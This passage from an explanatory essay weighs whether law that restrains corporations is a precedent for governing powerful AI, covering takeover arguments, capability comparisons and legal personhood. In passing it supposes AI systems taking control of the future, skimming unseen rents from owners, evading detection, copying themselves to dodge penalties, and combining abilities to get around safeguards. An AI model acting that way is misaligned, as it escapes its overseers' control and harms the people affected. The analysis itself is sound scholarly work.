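# Corporations as a precedent for living with powerful AI under law

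## The claim that corporations show how to live with AI

Some people who are hopeful about artificial intelligence (AI) point out that human societies already live with powerful artificial agents, namely large companies. These companies do things that no single person could do, pursue their own aims, and own property and sign contracts much as people do. Yet laws, courts and regulators on the whole keep them useful and limit the damage. If law can do that for companies, perhaps it can do the same for very capable AI. This argument is the corporate precedent. Pessimists also draw on the history of companies, which several writers see as a record of law failing.

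A corporation is an organisation that the law treats as a single body, separate from the people who own it or work in it. Stewart Kyd, who wrote the first English treatise on the subject in 1793–94, described it as many individuals united into one body that outlives its members. The novelist Charles Stross, in *Dude, you broke the future!* (2018), quotes Kyd's list of what such a body can do: take and grant property, contract obligations, sue and be sued. Anything the law allows to do these things in its own name is now called a legal person. A legal person need not have a mind. In 2017 New Zealand gave legal rights, duties and liabilities to a river, the Whanganui. A columnist in The News, a Pakistani newspaper, cited the river and argued that an AI system, unlike a river or a corporation, can make decisions on its own.

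In the debate about AI, a superintelligence is a system far more capable than any human at nearly all mental tasks, whether through speed, numbers or quality of thought. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system or an institution acts as the people it affects want it to. In an interview quoted in The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word more narrowly, for systems that match "what the people building them are seeking to achieve". A factory that makes its owners rich while polluting its neighbours' water is aligned in Bostrom's sense but badly misaligned in the wider one.

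### Five premises

Put in full, the argument needs five premises.

1. Corporations are more capable than any single person.
2. Their goals differ from the goals of the people around them.
3. The law gives them wide powers.
4. Societies have kept them in check all the same, and have done so largely by means of law.
5. Powerful AI will resemble corporations in the respects that matter.

The conclusion is that law can keep powerful AI in check too.

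Different evidence bears on each of these. The first requires comparing abilities, including which tasks get easier when thousands of people work on them and which don't. Company law is evidence on the third and part of the fourth, since it contains both the powers that legislators give corporations and the duties they attach. Lobbying is evidence on the second and the fourth, as is the extreme case of the English East India Company, which ruled territory. The fifth depends on what corporations need people for, and on what happens in companies where AI systems take over those jobs.

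The premises are also in tension. An optimist should want the first two to be strongly true, because controlling a weak or well-meaning corporation would not test the law. But the more powerful and self-interested corporations are, the harder it is to maintain that anyone controls them. The argument also depends heavily on the words "by means of law" in the fourth premise. Corporations may instead have stayed tolerable because workers could quit, because rivals held them back, or because large groups of people are clumsy, and those constraints might be missing in the case of AI.

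### Grace's substitution

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, used corporations to test the case for AI catastrophe in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). "X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Grace first lays out the case in three steps.

The first step is that superhuman AI systems, if people build them, will probably be goal-directed. Such systems are economically useful, training may produce them by accident, and a system with somewhat inconsistent aims may come under pressure to make them consistent. The second step is that their goals will probably be about as bad for humans as an empty universe. Nobody knows how to specify human values or reliably give a machine a chosen goal, and it is easy to find goals that are useful at first but ruinous later. The third step is that systems with bad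 goals take control of the future. This might happen quickly, through extraordinary abilities or a cycle of self-improvement, or slowly, as the systems accumulate power and resources.

Grace then rewrites the argument with "corporation" in place of "AI". Businesses profit from goal-directed behaviour, so the first step carries over. Most of the second step does too. It is hard to give a corporation any specific goal, let alone a humane one, and a firm that cares only about revenue might prosper for a time before it had the influence to pursue revenue in ways that blatantly harm society. This example is almost unchanged from the original, where the dangerous AI's sole objective was to maximise company revenue. The third step carries over because corporations accumulate resources more readily than individuals do. A few pieces fit badly, such as a line about machine learning, but Grace thinks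 they don't matter much to the argument.

By this reasoning, corporations should be about to destroy humanity or take the future away from it. Grace says that the argument does point to real problems with corporations, but that people do not generally consider those problems "existentially deadly". An argument that reaches a false conclusion when applied to a different subject proves too much, so at least one of its steps must be weaker than it looked.

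This argument doesn't show that AI is safe, and Grace doesn't claim that it does. She lists differences that might defeat the parallel. Corporations consist of humans, who can rein them in somewhat. Corporations may also lack the intelligence or coherence to end the world. She asks people who rely on such a difference to include it in their case for AI risk, so that the argument applies to AI but not to companies. Her overall view in the essay was that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, though she could not see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

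A weak point of the reductio is its assumption that the conclusion about corporations is false. Corporations have not destroyed the world so far, but there could still be a fair amount of risk that they, or the states that resemble them, will. Grace herself says that humans can control the trouble corporations cause "for some definition of 'under control'".

Grace observes in the same essay that society relies heavily on incentives, and that people with quite evil aims mostly do nothing too objectionable, because it isn't in their interest. Incentives can therefore restrain people with a wider range of aims than just decent ones. She expects this range to be smaller for more capable creatures such as advanced AI. If she is right, the corporate precedent weakens as AI improves, because legal penalties work by appealing to self-interest.

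### A reply about ceilings

In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argue that corporations, unlike AI systems, have no clear way of becoming more powerful than humanity. A firm outperforms its individual members, but they argue that a group of humans cannot scale up its abilities as far as AI systems can, for several reasons. One is that any corporation employs only a small fraction of humanity. Another is that a firm might become dangerous if its people coordinated perfectly, but in practice they only partly share its aims and lose a great deal to misunderstandings and conflicting efforts.

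This stems from a disagreement about the word "superhuman". Grace defines it as somewhat more capable than the most capable human, which plausibly already describes a big company, so on this definition the corporate parallel is close. Jenner and Treutlein prefer to say that people will keep building stronger systems until some of them could overpower everyone, in which case the parallel covers only the earlier, weaker systems.

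The reply works better against companies than against organisations in general, because governments also consist of quarrelling humans, yet some governments command nuclear arsenals. Still, the reply weakens the corporate precedent. If corporations are harmless to humanity because they hit a ceiling, then law has never had to restrain one that didn't, and premise 4 rests largely on corporations being weak. Jenner and Treutlein do think economic competition could lead to very bad outcomes in the long run, though much more slowly than AI is gaining ability.

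In replies to an online forum post, *What's the Difference between the AI Threat and the Multinational Mega Corporation?*, readers suggested further possible differences. One wrote that other states and companies hold each corporation in balance, whereas superhuman AI systems might outweigh all of them combined or side with one another. The same reader wrote that states and corporations rely on humans and so have no incentive to get rid of them. Unlike headcount and poor coordination, which limit what a corporation can do, reliance on people limits what it has reason to want, so it would restrain even a corporation of unlimited power for as long as the reliance lasted.

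### Companies as the keepers of AI

Grace uses corporations as a stand-in for AI, and the economist Robin Hanson also sees them as its supervisors. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, April 2023), he says that AI is supplied mainly by large organisations, including companies, non-profits and government bodies. He calls these organisations "superintelligent" because collectively they manage mental tasks far beyond any individual. They monitor and test their systems in detail, because testing is cheap and they are liable for the damage and embarrassment their systems cause. Law and competition therefore constrain the organisations, which in turn constrain the AI. Hanson expects the result to look like "lawful capitalism", with many suppliers, many systems, and able competitors for each of the best ones. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted this part of the essay in *Robin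 Hanson on AI and existential risk*, with the comment "common sense throughout".

Hanson treats AI alignment much like product quality. Suppliers and customers roughly choose the values a system's behaviour shows. They find mistakes by trying the system in unusual situations, and they bear most of the harm from the mistakes they miss. The worst failures he has in mind resemble a military coup or managers stealing from a firm's owners, which are bad but usually don't threaten the rest of the world. Where a failure could hurt outsiders more than the maker, he would extend liability law and perhaps require insurance.

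To explain why an AI system would obey the law, Hanson starts with why people do. He writes that economists do not think ingrained altruism is the main reason humans rarely break the law or band together to seize other people's property. On this view, people are deterred mostly by threats of punishment and disapproval, and also by the fear that a first successful seizure would make it easier for others to seize their property next. If so, an agent without human sympathies could still have reason to comply. The AI researcher Yann LeCun described a different mechanism in an online exchange, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He compared education and laws, which shape what people aim at, to terms that engineers could add to a machine's objective. LeCun's mechanism requires engineers who can reliably change a system's aims, while Hanson's requires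 only a system that has something to lose and expects to be caught.

Hanson accepts that catching misconduct is a problem. Economists use the term "agency rents" for what managers can skim off when distant owners cannot see exactly what is going on, and he expects AI systems that do hard-to-follow work to collect such rents too. He thinks owners can contain this with incentives, as they do with human managers, and that the economics literature so far offers no support for the fear that the rents would grow with the gap in intelligence. That seems weak reassurance, because the literature studies human managers and the gap in question has never existed. His claim about premise 4, that firms only rarely cheat customers in hidden ways or harm everyone a little through pollution, is also an assertion, unsupported by any count.

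He concedes that even if AI systems always obey the law, their share of wealth could grow until humans lived comfortably but no longer ran their own civilisation. In a sudden transition, people who own neither AI nor the things it needs could lose their livelihoods and, without charity or insurance, starve. A great many people would not accept these outcomes, even if they came about lawfully. He also thinks a coalition that includes AI systems could still seize property violently, as could one without them.

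### The same comparison as a warning

In his December 2017 talk at the Chaos Communication Congress, a gathering of computer enthusiasts in Leipzig, Stross called corporations "very old, very slow AIs". He accepts most of the premises the optimist needs. He agrees that corporations have goals and can replace employees much as a body replaces its cells. Whatever they make, they must bring in revenue or fail, so they share a drive like that of the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI that turns everything within reach into paperclips because its makers gave it no other aim.

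Stross even grants much of premise 4. In the 1930s, turn signals and four-wheel brakes were optional on cars. Seat belts were not standard in the 1950s, and cars of the early 1970s had no crumple zones. He credits regulation for the change. He also points out that the car, fuel and road-building industries together are still associated with about 1.25 million road deaths a year.

His worry is about corruption and speed. Industries can bribe officials or win them over, and legislators are slow. The European Union's rule on cookie notices, which tell website visitors about tracking, arrived in 2011. Stross thinks it would have been a good idea in the mid-1990s, and by 2011 websites had other means of tracking. The European Court of Justice ruled that Uber is a taxi service when the company was eight years old and had already spread around the world. If human institutions have this much trouble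 with slow AIs, he argues, they will have more with AIs that change faster than any court can sit. That is an attack on premise 5 at one definite point, and it doesn't depend on AI having sinister goals. (Stross in fact saw little sign in 2017 of self-directed, human-like AI. He was thinking of self-optimising tools.)

Ted Chiang, also a science fiction writer, published his version the same month in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*. He begins with Elon Musk's example of an AI whose task is picking strawberries and that ends up covering the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang used to find it odd that such a machine could outthink everyone yet never consider whether its plan was a good idea. Then it struck him that corporations are already machines without this kind of insight. The people in charge can reflect, but the market doesn't reward them for it. He thinks governments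 should supply the missing oversight but had left the internet almost entirely unregulated. He complains that society did nothing to align Facebook's and Amazon's goals with the public good. Large technology firms had also escaped antitrust action because their dominance did not raise prices for consumers and so did not meet the traditional criteria for a monopoly.

So Chiang rejects premise 4, at least for technology companies, but he draws neither hope nor alarm about AI from this. He thinks the fear of superintelligence comes from businessmen imagining that a machine would behave as they do, and that the concentration of power in a few firms deserves attention instead.

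In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander objects to that last inference. He accepts that corporations and future AI systems are both non-human processes that push hard towards a goal and disregard the rest of what people value, but argues that a likeness between two things cannot show that one of them is imaginary. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, he writes, and nobody infers from this that there will never be fusion power. His objection doesn't affect Chiang's complaint about companies. It does apply to optimists who conclude from the resemblance that AI will turn out as manageable as corporations, because a similar mechanism is a reason to investigate that mechanism, not to assume the same outcome.

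The political theorist David Runciman takes the comparison furthest. In *The Handover* (2023), he treats modern states and corporations as superhuman artificial agents that people began to build in the seventeenth century. People could copy the design from place to place, and it worked regardless of who staffed it. Runciman gives these agents much of the credit for the growth in wealth and the doubling of life expectancy over the past two centuries. He calls this change the "First Singularity", after the futurists' term for a transformation they expect from AI. He also blames these agents for world wars, colonial exploitation and environmental ruin, and notes that they have the power to kill everyone. Although he writes that this hasn't happened yet, he doesn't rule it out.

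Runciman's account complicates the optimist's case in two ways. First, he says that states and corporations have never fully escaped their human origins and make-up, but that thinking machines may change that. He raises the possibility that states, corporations and AI systems will cooperate with one another and leave people out. Second, he puts states and corporations in the same class. The optimist says that "societies" keep companies in check, but the state passes the statutes, runs the courts and collects the fines. On Runciman's view, then, premise 4 describes one superhuman agent restraining another, which individuals never managed to do alone.

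### What a precedent can establish

The corporate precedent shows that law can, under certain conditions, restrain agents that outclass any individual. It doesn't show that restraint was assured even under those conditions, and it provides almost no evidence about what happens where they are absent. Similarly, a town that has lived behind a levee for a hundred years knows that the levee can hold back floods like those in the past, but knows little about how it would handle one twice as high.

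The main task is therefore to find out which conditions let people live with corporations. The writers above name several. Corporations depend on people at every level, their members coordinate badly, they face rivals of similar strength, courts can sometimes keep up with them, and a state can usually overpower them. An optimist doesn't have to show that all of these will hold for AI. Some may have contributed nothing, and some may have substitutes; Hanson's competing suppliers are one, and a state with capable AI systems of its own might be another. But someone who cites the precedent without saying which conditions made it work has given no reason to expect the same result with AI. The same question applies to Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein's proposal to give AI systems property and contract rights, since trade keeps the peace only while both sides gain from it.

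Warnings drawn from corporate history have the same limit. The cookie rule and the Uber ruling came late, which shows that law can lag behind a fast industry, but seat belt rules show that it can also catch up.

Cars had been on the road for decades before seat belts became standard, and a great many people died in the meantime. Much of the law that restrains companies was likewise written after the harm had happened, which works as long as people survive to write it. The history of corporations contains no example of law succeeding or failing against the quick route to catastrophe, the first of the two Grace describes.

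## What corporations can do that single people cannot

The corporate precedent rests on the premise that corporations are more capable than any single person. The computer scientist Kuipers (2012), in *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures*, argues that people already share the planet with a second kind of intelligent being, the corporation. He reasons that a corporation fits a leading textbook's definition of an intelligent agent because it solves problems and decides how best to achieve its goals. But a chess program also fits that definition, so meeting it doesn't show how much more capable corporations are than people, or at which tasks.

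### Three kinds of superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes three ways in which a mind could outclass human ones. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. One of his examples, quoted in *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, is a simulated brain that runs ten thousand times faster than a biological one and could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing system in many general fields. A quality superintelligence can do mental work that humans in practice can't do at all. Bostrom's analogy for this kind is the difference between humans and other animals, according to *Superintelligence 5*, Katja Grace's reading-group summary of the chapter.

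Corporations resemble collective superintelligence more than any other kind. AISafety.info, a website that introduces newcomers to AI risk, points out that a firm can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once. But no number of employees could write an operating system in one minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity in Einstein's place.

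No existing company qualifies even as a "collective superintelligence" in Bostrom's sense, because he measures that kind against present-day organisations. (He does allow that modern humanity might approach superintelligence by the standards of the Pleistocene.) *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, sets a similar bar. It defines superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and that needs at most a tenth of the time. The paper likens a group of that size to a large corporation, so on its definition a corporation is roughly what a superintelligence has to beat. Hanson uses the word in a much weaker sense when he calls large organisations "superintelligent".

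### Work that divides and work that doesn't

In *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky compared the two ability by ability. Most of his comparison depends on whether many people can work on a task in parallel. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any single Boeing engineer could. But if a company the size of Microsoft had played the board game Go in 2010, even with its strongest player choosing the moves, it probably wouldn't have played much above that person's level, and it would have lost to the world champion.

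Robert Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, explains why the gains from adding people are limited. People can specialise, as when a rocket company hires one expert on engines and another on aerodynamics. That makes the company broader than any individual, but in each field it is only about as good as its best specialist. A group can also collect ideas from everyone and keep the best one. Miles models the quality of an idea as a random draw from a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. On average, the best idea then scores about 131 with ten people, 150 with a hundred and 165 with a thousand, so each tenfold increase in staff adds less than the one before. (Miles reports lower figures, about 125 for a hundred people and 135 for a thousand, which would fit a curve roughly half as wide.)

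Real groups do worse than this. Colleagues tend to have similar ideas, so a hundred of them don't produce a hundred independent ideas. Someone also has to recognise the best idea. In 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that a commentator took for a mistake, and Miles says it pretty much won the game. If an employee of the imaginary Go-playing company had suggested that move, the company would almost certainly have rejected it. A firm's strategy can't be much better than what its decision-makers can recognise as good.

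Adding people also eventually saves almost no time. Suppose a job would take one worker 100 days. Ten of those days are steps that must be done in sequence, and any number of people can share the other 90 days of work. With *n* workers, the job takes 10 + 90/*n* days. Nine workers need 20 days, ninety need 11, and nine hundred need 10.1. No number of workers can finish in under ten days, so the job can't be done more than ten times faster. In general, if a share *s* of the work is sequential, the speed-up is 1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*), which approaches 1/*s* as *n* grows. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Organisations speed up less than this formula predicts, because it assumes that coordinating workers takes no time.

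A worker who thought and acted ten times faster would finish the whole job alone in ten days, and ninety such workers would finish it in 1.1 days. Greater speed shortens the steps that must be done one after another, which adding staff can't do.

Miles makes a related distinction between throughput, the amount of work a system completes in a given period, and latency, the time it takes to complete any one thing. A corporation, like a computer disk sent by post, has high throughput but terrible latency. Grace's summary gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a Target store. An employee can react at once, but no faster than any other person would. Target may well have been cleverer than an individual in setting up the procedures and incentives that put the employee there, but that thinking might have taken months or years. Miles believes this slowness is a big part of what makes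 corporations controllable, because even governments can sometimes move fast enough to deal with them.

### Kasparov against the World

Yudkowsky thinks corporate strategy resembles Go more than aircraft design. He also cites a 1999 chess game between the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and the World Team, which anyone could join by voting online. Microsoft (1999), which hosted the game, counted more than 58,000 voters from over 75 countries. Kasparov made a move every 48 hours, and the team had 24 hours to vote on its reply, with advice from four players aged 14 to 19. Kasparov won after four months, when 51 percent of the team voted to resign at move 62.

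Kasparov beat tens of thousands of people, but the crowd gained more from working together than the result suggests. According to Michael Nielsen's *Kasparov versus the World*, he often couldn't tell who was winning, and the game swung decisively his way only after move 51. He also had the advantage of reading the team's public discussions. Nobody on the team was as strong as he was, and on one move 2.4 percent of the votes went to illegal moves. In an earlier game of this type, the former champion Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten the crowd.

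Nielsen credits better coordination, much of it the work of Irina Krush, the 15-year-old US women's champion. She gathered the best ideas from the team's forum and from outside grandmasters, and published them as a tree of possible moves and replies. From move 10 to move 50, the World always played the move she recommended. A chess player who commented on the essay instead credits a few strong players, who he thinks were helped by the slow pace because they could consult books and try out moves on a board. He would have bet that three good grandmasters working together would beat Kasparov.

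On either account, a group played better than any of its members at a task that doesn't divide neatly, which is more than Yudkowsky's Go example would suggest. A reader of AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* argues more generally that a firm's structure might give it abilities beyond those of parallel work. But good organisation and a day per move raised the World only to roughly the level of the best human player.

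### Foresight, strategy and self-improvement

Yudkowsky tests an agent's foresight by asking whether any human can systematically improve on its predictions. The share prices of large companies pass this test fairly well, since anyone who spots an error can make money by trading on it. The companies themselves fail it, as their share prices often drop after they do something stupid because investors see a mistake the managers missed. A company could set up an internal prediction market, where employees bet on near-term events such as whether a product will ship on time. Extremely few have done so, and Yudkowsky suggests this is because the forecasts embarrass overconfident managers.

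Strategic judgement is even harder to pool, because nobody knows how to combine it the way a market combines people's predictions. People can often see a better way for a corporation to reach its goals than the one it is taking. Yudkowsky thinks corporations are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee, and often worse than their chief executive.

Corporations also have little ability to improve their own thinking. A firm can hire, train and reorganise, but it runs on human brains and can't redesign them. Yudkowsky says attempts at something similar tend to bog the company down in bureaucracy. This is a bit harsh, since double-entry bookkeeping and the assembly line did make firms much more capable. But such inventions spread over decades, and none made the next one arrive much faster. An AI system that could rewrite its own algorithms might gain far more from doing so.

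### Whether a firm has aims of its own

All of this treats the corporation as having goals. A group agent is an organisation that forms aims and acts on them in a way that can't be reduced to any one member. *Group Agency* (2011), by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, sets out the theory, and List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) extends it to machines. On his account, an agent represents how things are, has goals for how they should be, and can act on both. Firms and states can meet these conditions, but a random collection of pedestrians can't. List thinks we have provisional grounds for taking a firm's agency literally, because social scientists can't make sense of what firms do without it. He also describes group agents as a special case of AI, with people in place of electronic hardware.

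A firm can take a position that no one in it holds. Suppose three directors agree to build a factory only if demand is sufficient, the site is safe and the loan is affordable. Each doubts that a different condition is met, so all three privately oppose the factory. If they vote on each condition separately, each passes by two votes to one, and the company builds a factory that none of its directors wanted. If they vote on the factory itself, the company rejects it unanimously, even though a majority accepts each reason for building it. List and Pettit have proved general results of this kind. A group can't always keep its views consistent if it decides each question only by counting members' opinions on that question.

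*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes a dispute between the philosophers Peter French and Manuel Velasquez over whether firms are agents. French argued that a company's organisation chart and decision rules turn the acts of individuals into a corporate decision. Velasquez replied that a company's actions always originate in its members, and that it has intentions only in an "as-if" sense.

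For many legal purposes the dispute makes little difference, because a fine works as long as the company's behaviour changes in response. It matters more when the precedent is applied to AI. If Velasquez is right, company law has only ever restrained people, and an AI system with no people inside it would be a new kind of target for the law. List sides with French but concedes that a group agent consists of humans, whereas humans typically only design and operate an AI system, which may run with little or no human input.

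Group agents also tend to pursue their goals less consistently than a single mind might. Yudkowsky's example is an executive who passes up a profit for the company out of fear of personal legal liability. If a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, the people who took the greatest legal risks would collect only part of the benefit. Directors and employees won't do whatever it takes to keep their company alive, and sometimes they are lazy.

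An AI system needn't be a single mind either. Genewein and colleagues write that one superintelligence might consist of millions of instances running at once. Copies of one program that share their memories would presumably disagree less than employees do, but nobody has built such a system, so this is a guess. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) points out that even today, a group of AI agents might combine individually harmless abilities to get around safeguards and carry out a cyberattack. The paper is mainly about when it makes sense to treat such a group as one agent, which is also List's problem.

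### AI at the end of 2026

Genewein and colleagues list the advantages of digital minds that grow with computing power. AI systems can take in and produce information faster, think faster, hold more in memory and move to better hardware. Operators can copy them exactly, memories included, and the copies can share what they learn directly. The cost of running them is also falling, faster than any company can expect its wage bill for the same work to fall. If the computing cost of a fixed task drops fourfold each year, which is a conservative estimate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

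In mathematics, an AI system has already succeeded where organised human effort had failed. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann hypothesised that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that this gives the tightest possible limit on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude couldn't resolve the hypothesis but had produced a related result while trying. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* judged the hypothesis no closer to a solution, and mentioned the $1 million prize for a proof.

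On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude and written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checking programs had accepted it.

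It isn't clear which of Bostrom's three kinds of superiority this represents. The length of the proof suggests that speed and volume contributed. Claude also had a human collaborator, and the proof relies on already published results and on Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. Mathematicians had never worked on the problem as a single organisation with paid staff and a plan. But generations of them had tried to solve it, with a common literature and a large prize on offer, so a shortage of people was probably not the main obstacle.

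Success at one famous conjecture is weak evidence about ordinary office work, though. Genewein and colleagues consider current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to match a typical person across most mental tasks. They warn that progress may be uneven. Many tasks may still require humans, and those tasks would then hold back the rest of the economy.

A decent company does a lot of ordinary work to an acceptable standard every week because its employees check and correct each other. An AI system that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis might still fall short at some of that work. So the first premise holds for both corporations and AI systems, but perhaps for different tasks.

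### Which gaps matter to law

Corporations and AI systems can both do many things at once, cover more fields than any one person, make plans, and model people well enough to deceive them. Legal systems have long governed agents with these abilities. For example, safety inspectors regulate Boeing even though none of them could design an airliner alone.

A government that hires more judges can hear more cases, but it still can't finish a complex case in an afternoon, because legal steps mostly have to happen in order. Investigators gather evidence before anyone brings charges, the defence needs time to answer, and an appeal has to wait for the verdict. This slowness has been tolerable with corporations because they are slow too. The companies in Stross's examples of late rulings all still needed meetings to make decisions. A fast AI system might take millions of actions between a complaint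 and the first hearing.

Differences in quality affect whether anyone can tell that something is wrong. People devise a company's schemes, so a human investigator can usually work them out. A strategy as strange as AlphaGo's move might look harmless, or just foolish, until it succeeded. The Riemann proof suggests that machine checking could be a partial remedy. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that by 21 November he had run the proof's 175,187 files through his own machine checks without an error. His guide for human readers, a 265-page draft dated a day later, still rested on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove outright, so the proof was checked well before it was understood. But this worked because the hypothesis has an exact statement for a program to check the proof against. Few legal duties are stated that exactly. With "reasonable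 care", for example, a court decides afterwards what the duty required in the circumstances.

An agent with better foresight and more consistent goals will respond more reliably to a penalty it expects, but it will also be better at working out when nobody will catch it. Which effect is stronger depends on how good the enforcers are, and they can use AI too.

The remaining difference between AI and corporations is self-improvement. Legislators can write rules for companies assuming that next year's companies will have much the same abilities as this year's. AI abilities can change faster than most legislatures can pass a statute. Anthropic's models, for example, went from a related result on the Riemann hypothesis to a full proof in about three months.

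## How law creates corporations and restrains them

Almost anyone can create a corporation. In most US states the founder files a short form with the company's name and an address for legal papers, pays a fee, and often has a new legal person within days. Before the nineteenth century, a company generally needed its own charter from a monarch or a legislature, and the charter specified the company's purpose. New York let manufacturers incorporate by registration in 1811, and Britain passed a general registration act in 1844. Legislators now mostly grant the same broad powers to every company that files the form.

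### Who can reach the property

A registered company owns property in its own name. The law professors Hansmann and Kraakman argue in *The Essential Role of Organizational Law* (2000) that this separate pool of property is the one thing company law provides that private contracts could not. The separation matters because it determines which creditors can claim that property.

Suppose Ana and Ben each own half of a bakery company. The bakery has $100,000 of property and owes its suppliers $60,000, so the shares are worth $40,000 in total. Ana has $50,000 in savings, but she owes $150,000 after a bad investment of her own. Ben has no debts and owns a $400,000 house.

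Entity shielding is the rule that protects a company's assets from its owners' personal creditors. Suppose Ana, who owns half of a bakery company, goes bankrupt, and her personal creditors are still owed $100,000 after taking her savings. They cannot seize the bakery's ovens. At most they can take over her shares, worth about $20,000, and a half-owner generally can't force the company to close and sell its assets, because that takes a majority. The bakery's suppliers keep the first claim on all $100,000 of its property.

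Now suppose Ana is solvent, but a flood ruins most of the equipment and leaves the bakery with $30,000. The suppliers get the $30,000 and lose the other $30,000 they are owed. Ana's and Ben's shares are worthless, but the suppliers can't take her savings or his house. Under this second rule, limited liability, owners can lose what they invested, but they do not owe the company's debts.

Limited liability is the better known of the two rules, but Hansmann and Kraakman consider it much less important than entity shielding. A bakery could get most of limited liability by contract, if each supplier agreed not to pursue the owners. To get entity shielding by contract, Ana and Ben would need the consent of all their personal lenders, including future ones. A company with a million shareholders could not get all those consents. Without entity shielding, suppliers would also have to worry about every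 owner's private finances. Hansmann and Kraakman later traced the history of entity shielding with Richard Squire in *Law and the Rise of the Firm* (2006), and again ranked it above limited liability.

Entity shielding also comes in degrees. In the ordinary partnerships that Hansmann and Kraakman describe, the business's creditors have first claim on its assets, but a bankrupt partner's creditors can generally force the partnership to close. A charity has the strongest form, since its beneficiaries have no shares for anyone to take.

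These rules make companies powerful, because a firm can build up property for a century while its owners die, quarrel and go broke. They also make companies easier to punish, because a court can seize the same property that reassures suppliers, and the owners' other creditors can't take it. The rules are worse for strangers. A supplier who distrusts the bakery can demand cash in advance or a personal guarantee from Ben, but a pedestrian run over by the bakery's van had no chance to negotiate beforehand.

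### Acting through people

A company can't sign a contract or drive a van, so the law has to decide whose acts count as the company's. Directors and the people they authorise can bind it. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib explain in *How to Count AIs* (2026) that traditional companies depend on identifying these people individually, because otherwise nobody could tell whether someone with authority had acted. Companies are also generally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, and in 1909 the US Supreme Court extended this liability to crimes.

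This arrangement gives the law two targets for most corporate wrongs, the company and the person who acted for it. It also gives ordinary employees a chance to refuse to take part. AI systems are harder to single out than companies, which have registered names and addresses. Arbel and colleagues point out that AI agents can copy themselves, merge and vanish, and a penalty that falls on the wrong agent deters nobody.

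### What a state may take back

If legislators give corporations their powers, it seems they should be able to revoke those powers. Whether they can depends partly on what a corporation is, which lawyers have never agreed on. In *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), the legal scholar Simon Chesterman sorts their answers into three groups.

One theory treats the corporation as a grant of the state. In 1819, Chief Justice John Marshall gave the classic description of a corporation as an "artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law". On this theory, a legislature that removes a corporation's power is only changing the terms of its own grant. But Marshall's ruling in the same case limited the state's ability to do this. New Hampshire had tried to rewrite Dartmouth College's charter, and the Court held that the charter was a contract, which the state couldn't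 alter by itself. States responded by reserving the right to change the terms of charters. According to Bloomberg Government's *Dark Money Critics Wield Corporate Law Against Citizens United*, every state passed such a law or constitutional amendment, and all of them are effectively still on the books.

Under the second theory, a corporation is an association of people, and the corporate "person" is shorthand for their private agreements. On this view, taking away a corporation's powers takes something from its members, who have rights of their own. The Supreme Court reasoned partly this way in *Citizens United* (2010), which lets corporations spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they act independently of candidates.

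The third theory holds that a corporation is a real entity with interests of its own, much like List and Pettit's group agents. A real agent might have some claim to fair treatment, so dissolving it would need the same sort of justification as punishment. It can also deserve punishment. Chesterman notes that theorists and sociologists favour this view more than legislators and judges do, and that in practice the state still decides who gets recognition. He also cites the philosopher John Dewey's century-old remark that courts and legislators do their work without agreeing on any theory.

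*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) draws a distinction that may matter more for AI, between persons the law constitutes, such as companies, and persons it only recognises, such as human beings. A legislature can abolish a company by law but can't do that to a human. An AI system with legal status would have features of both. Withdrawing that status would cancel its contracts and its title to property, but the software could go on running with all its abilities. A company is more fragile because its members' authority, pay and shared property all depend on its legal status.

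### Montana redefines the corporation

Montana's voters applied the first theory in November 2026. The Transparent Election Initiative, a campaign group, wanted to get around *Citizens United* without contradicting it. It reasoned that the ruling protects corporate speech but does not oblige a state to create corporations with the power to spend on politics. An early draft proposed revoking every corporate power and then granting back only those needed to conduct business (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025).

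The campaign took several attempts. The state's justices unanimously rejected its first proposed constitutional amendment in January 2026, the broadcaster KPAX reported, because an amendment in Montana may make only one substantive change. Under a second version, CI-135, a corporation that spent on politics would lose all its charter privileges until the state reinstated them. In April the Montana Supreme Court (2026) held that the attorney general had been wrong to find this text legally deficient.

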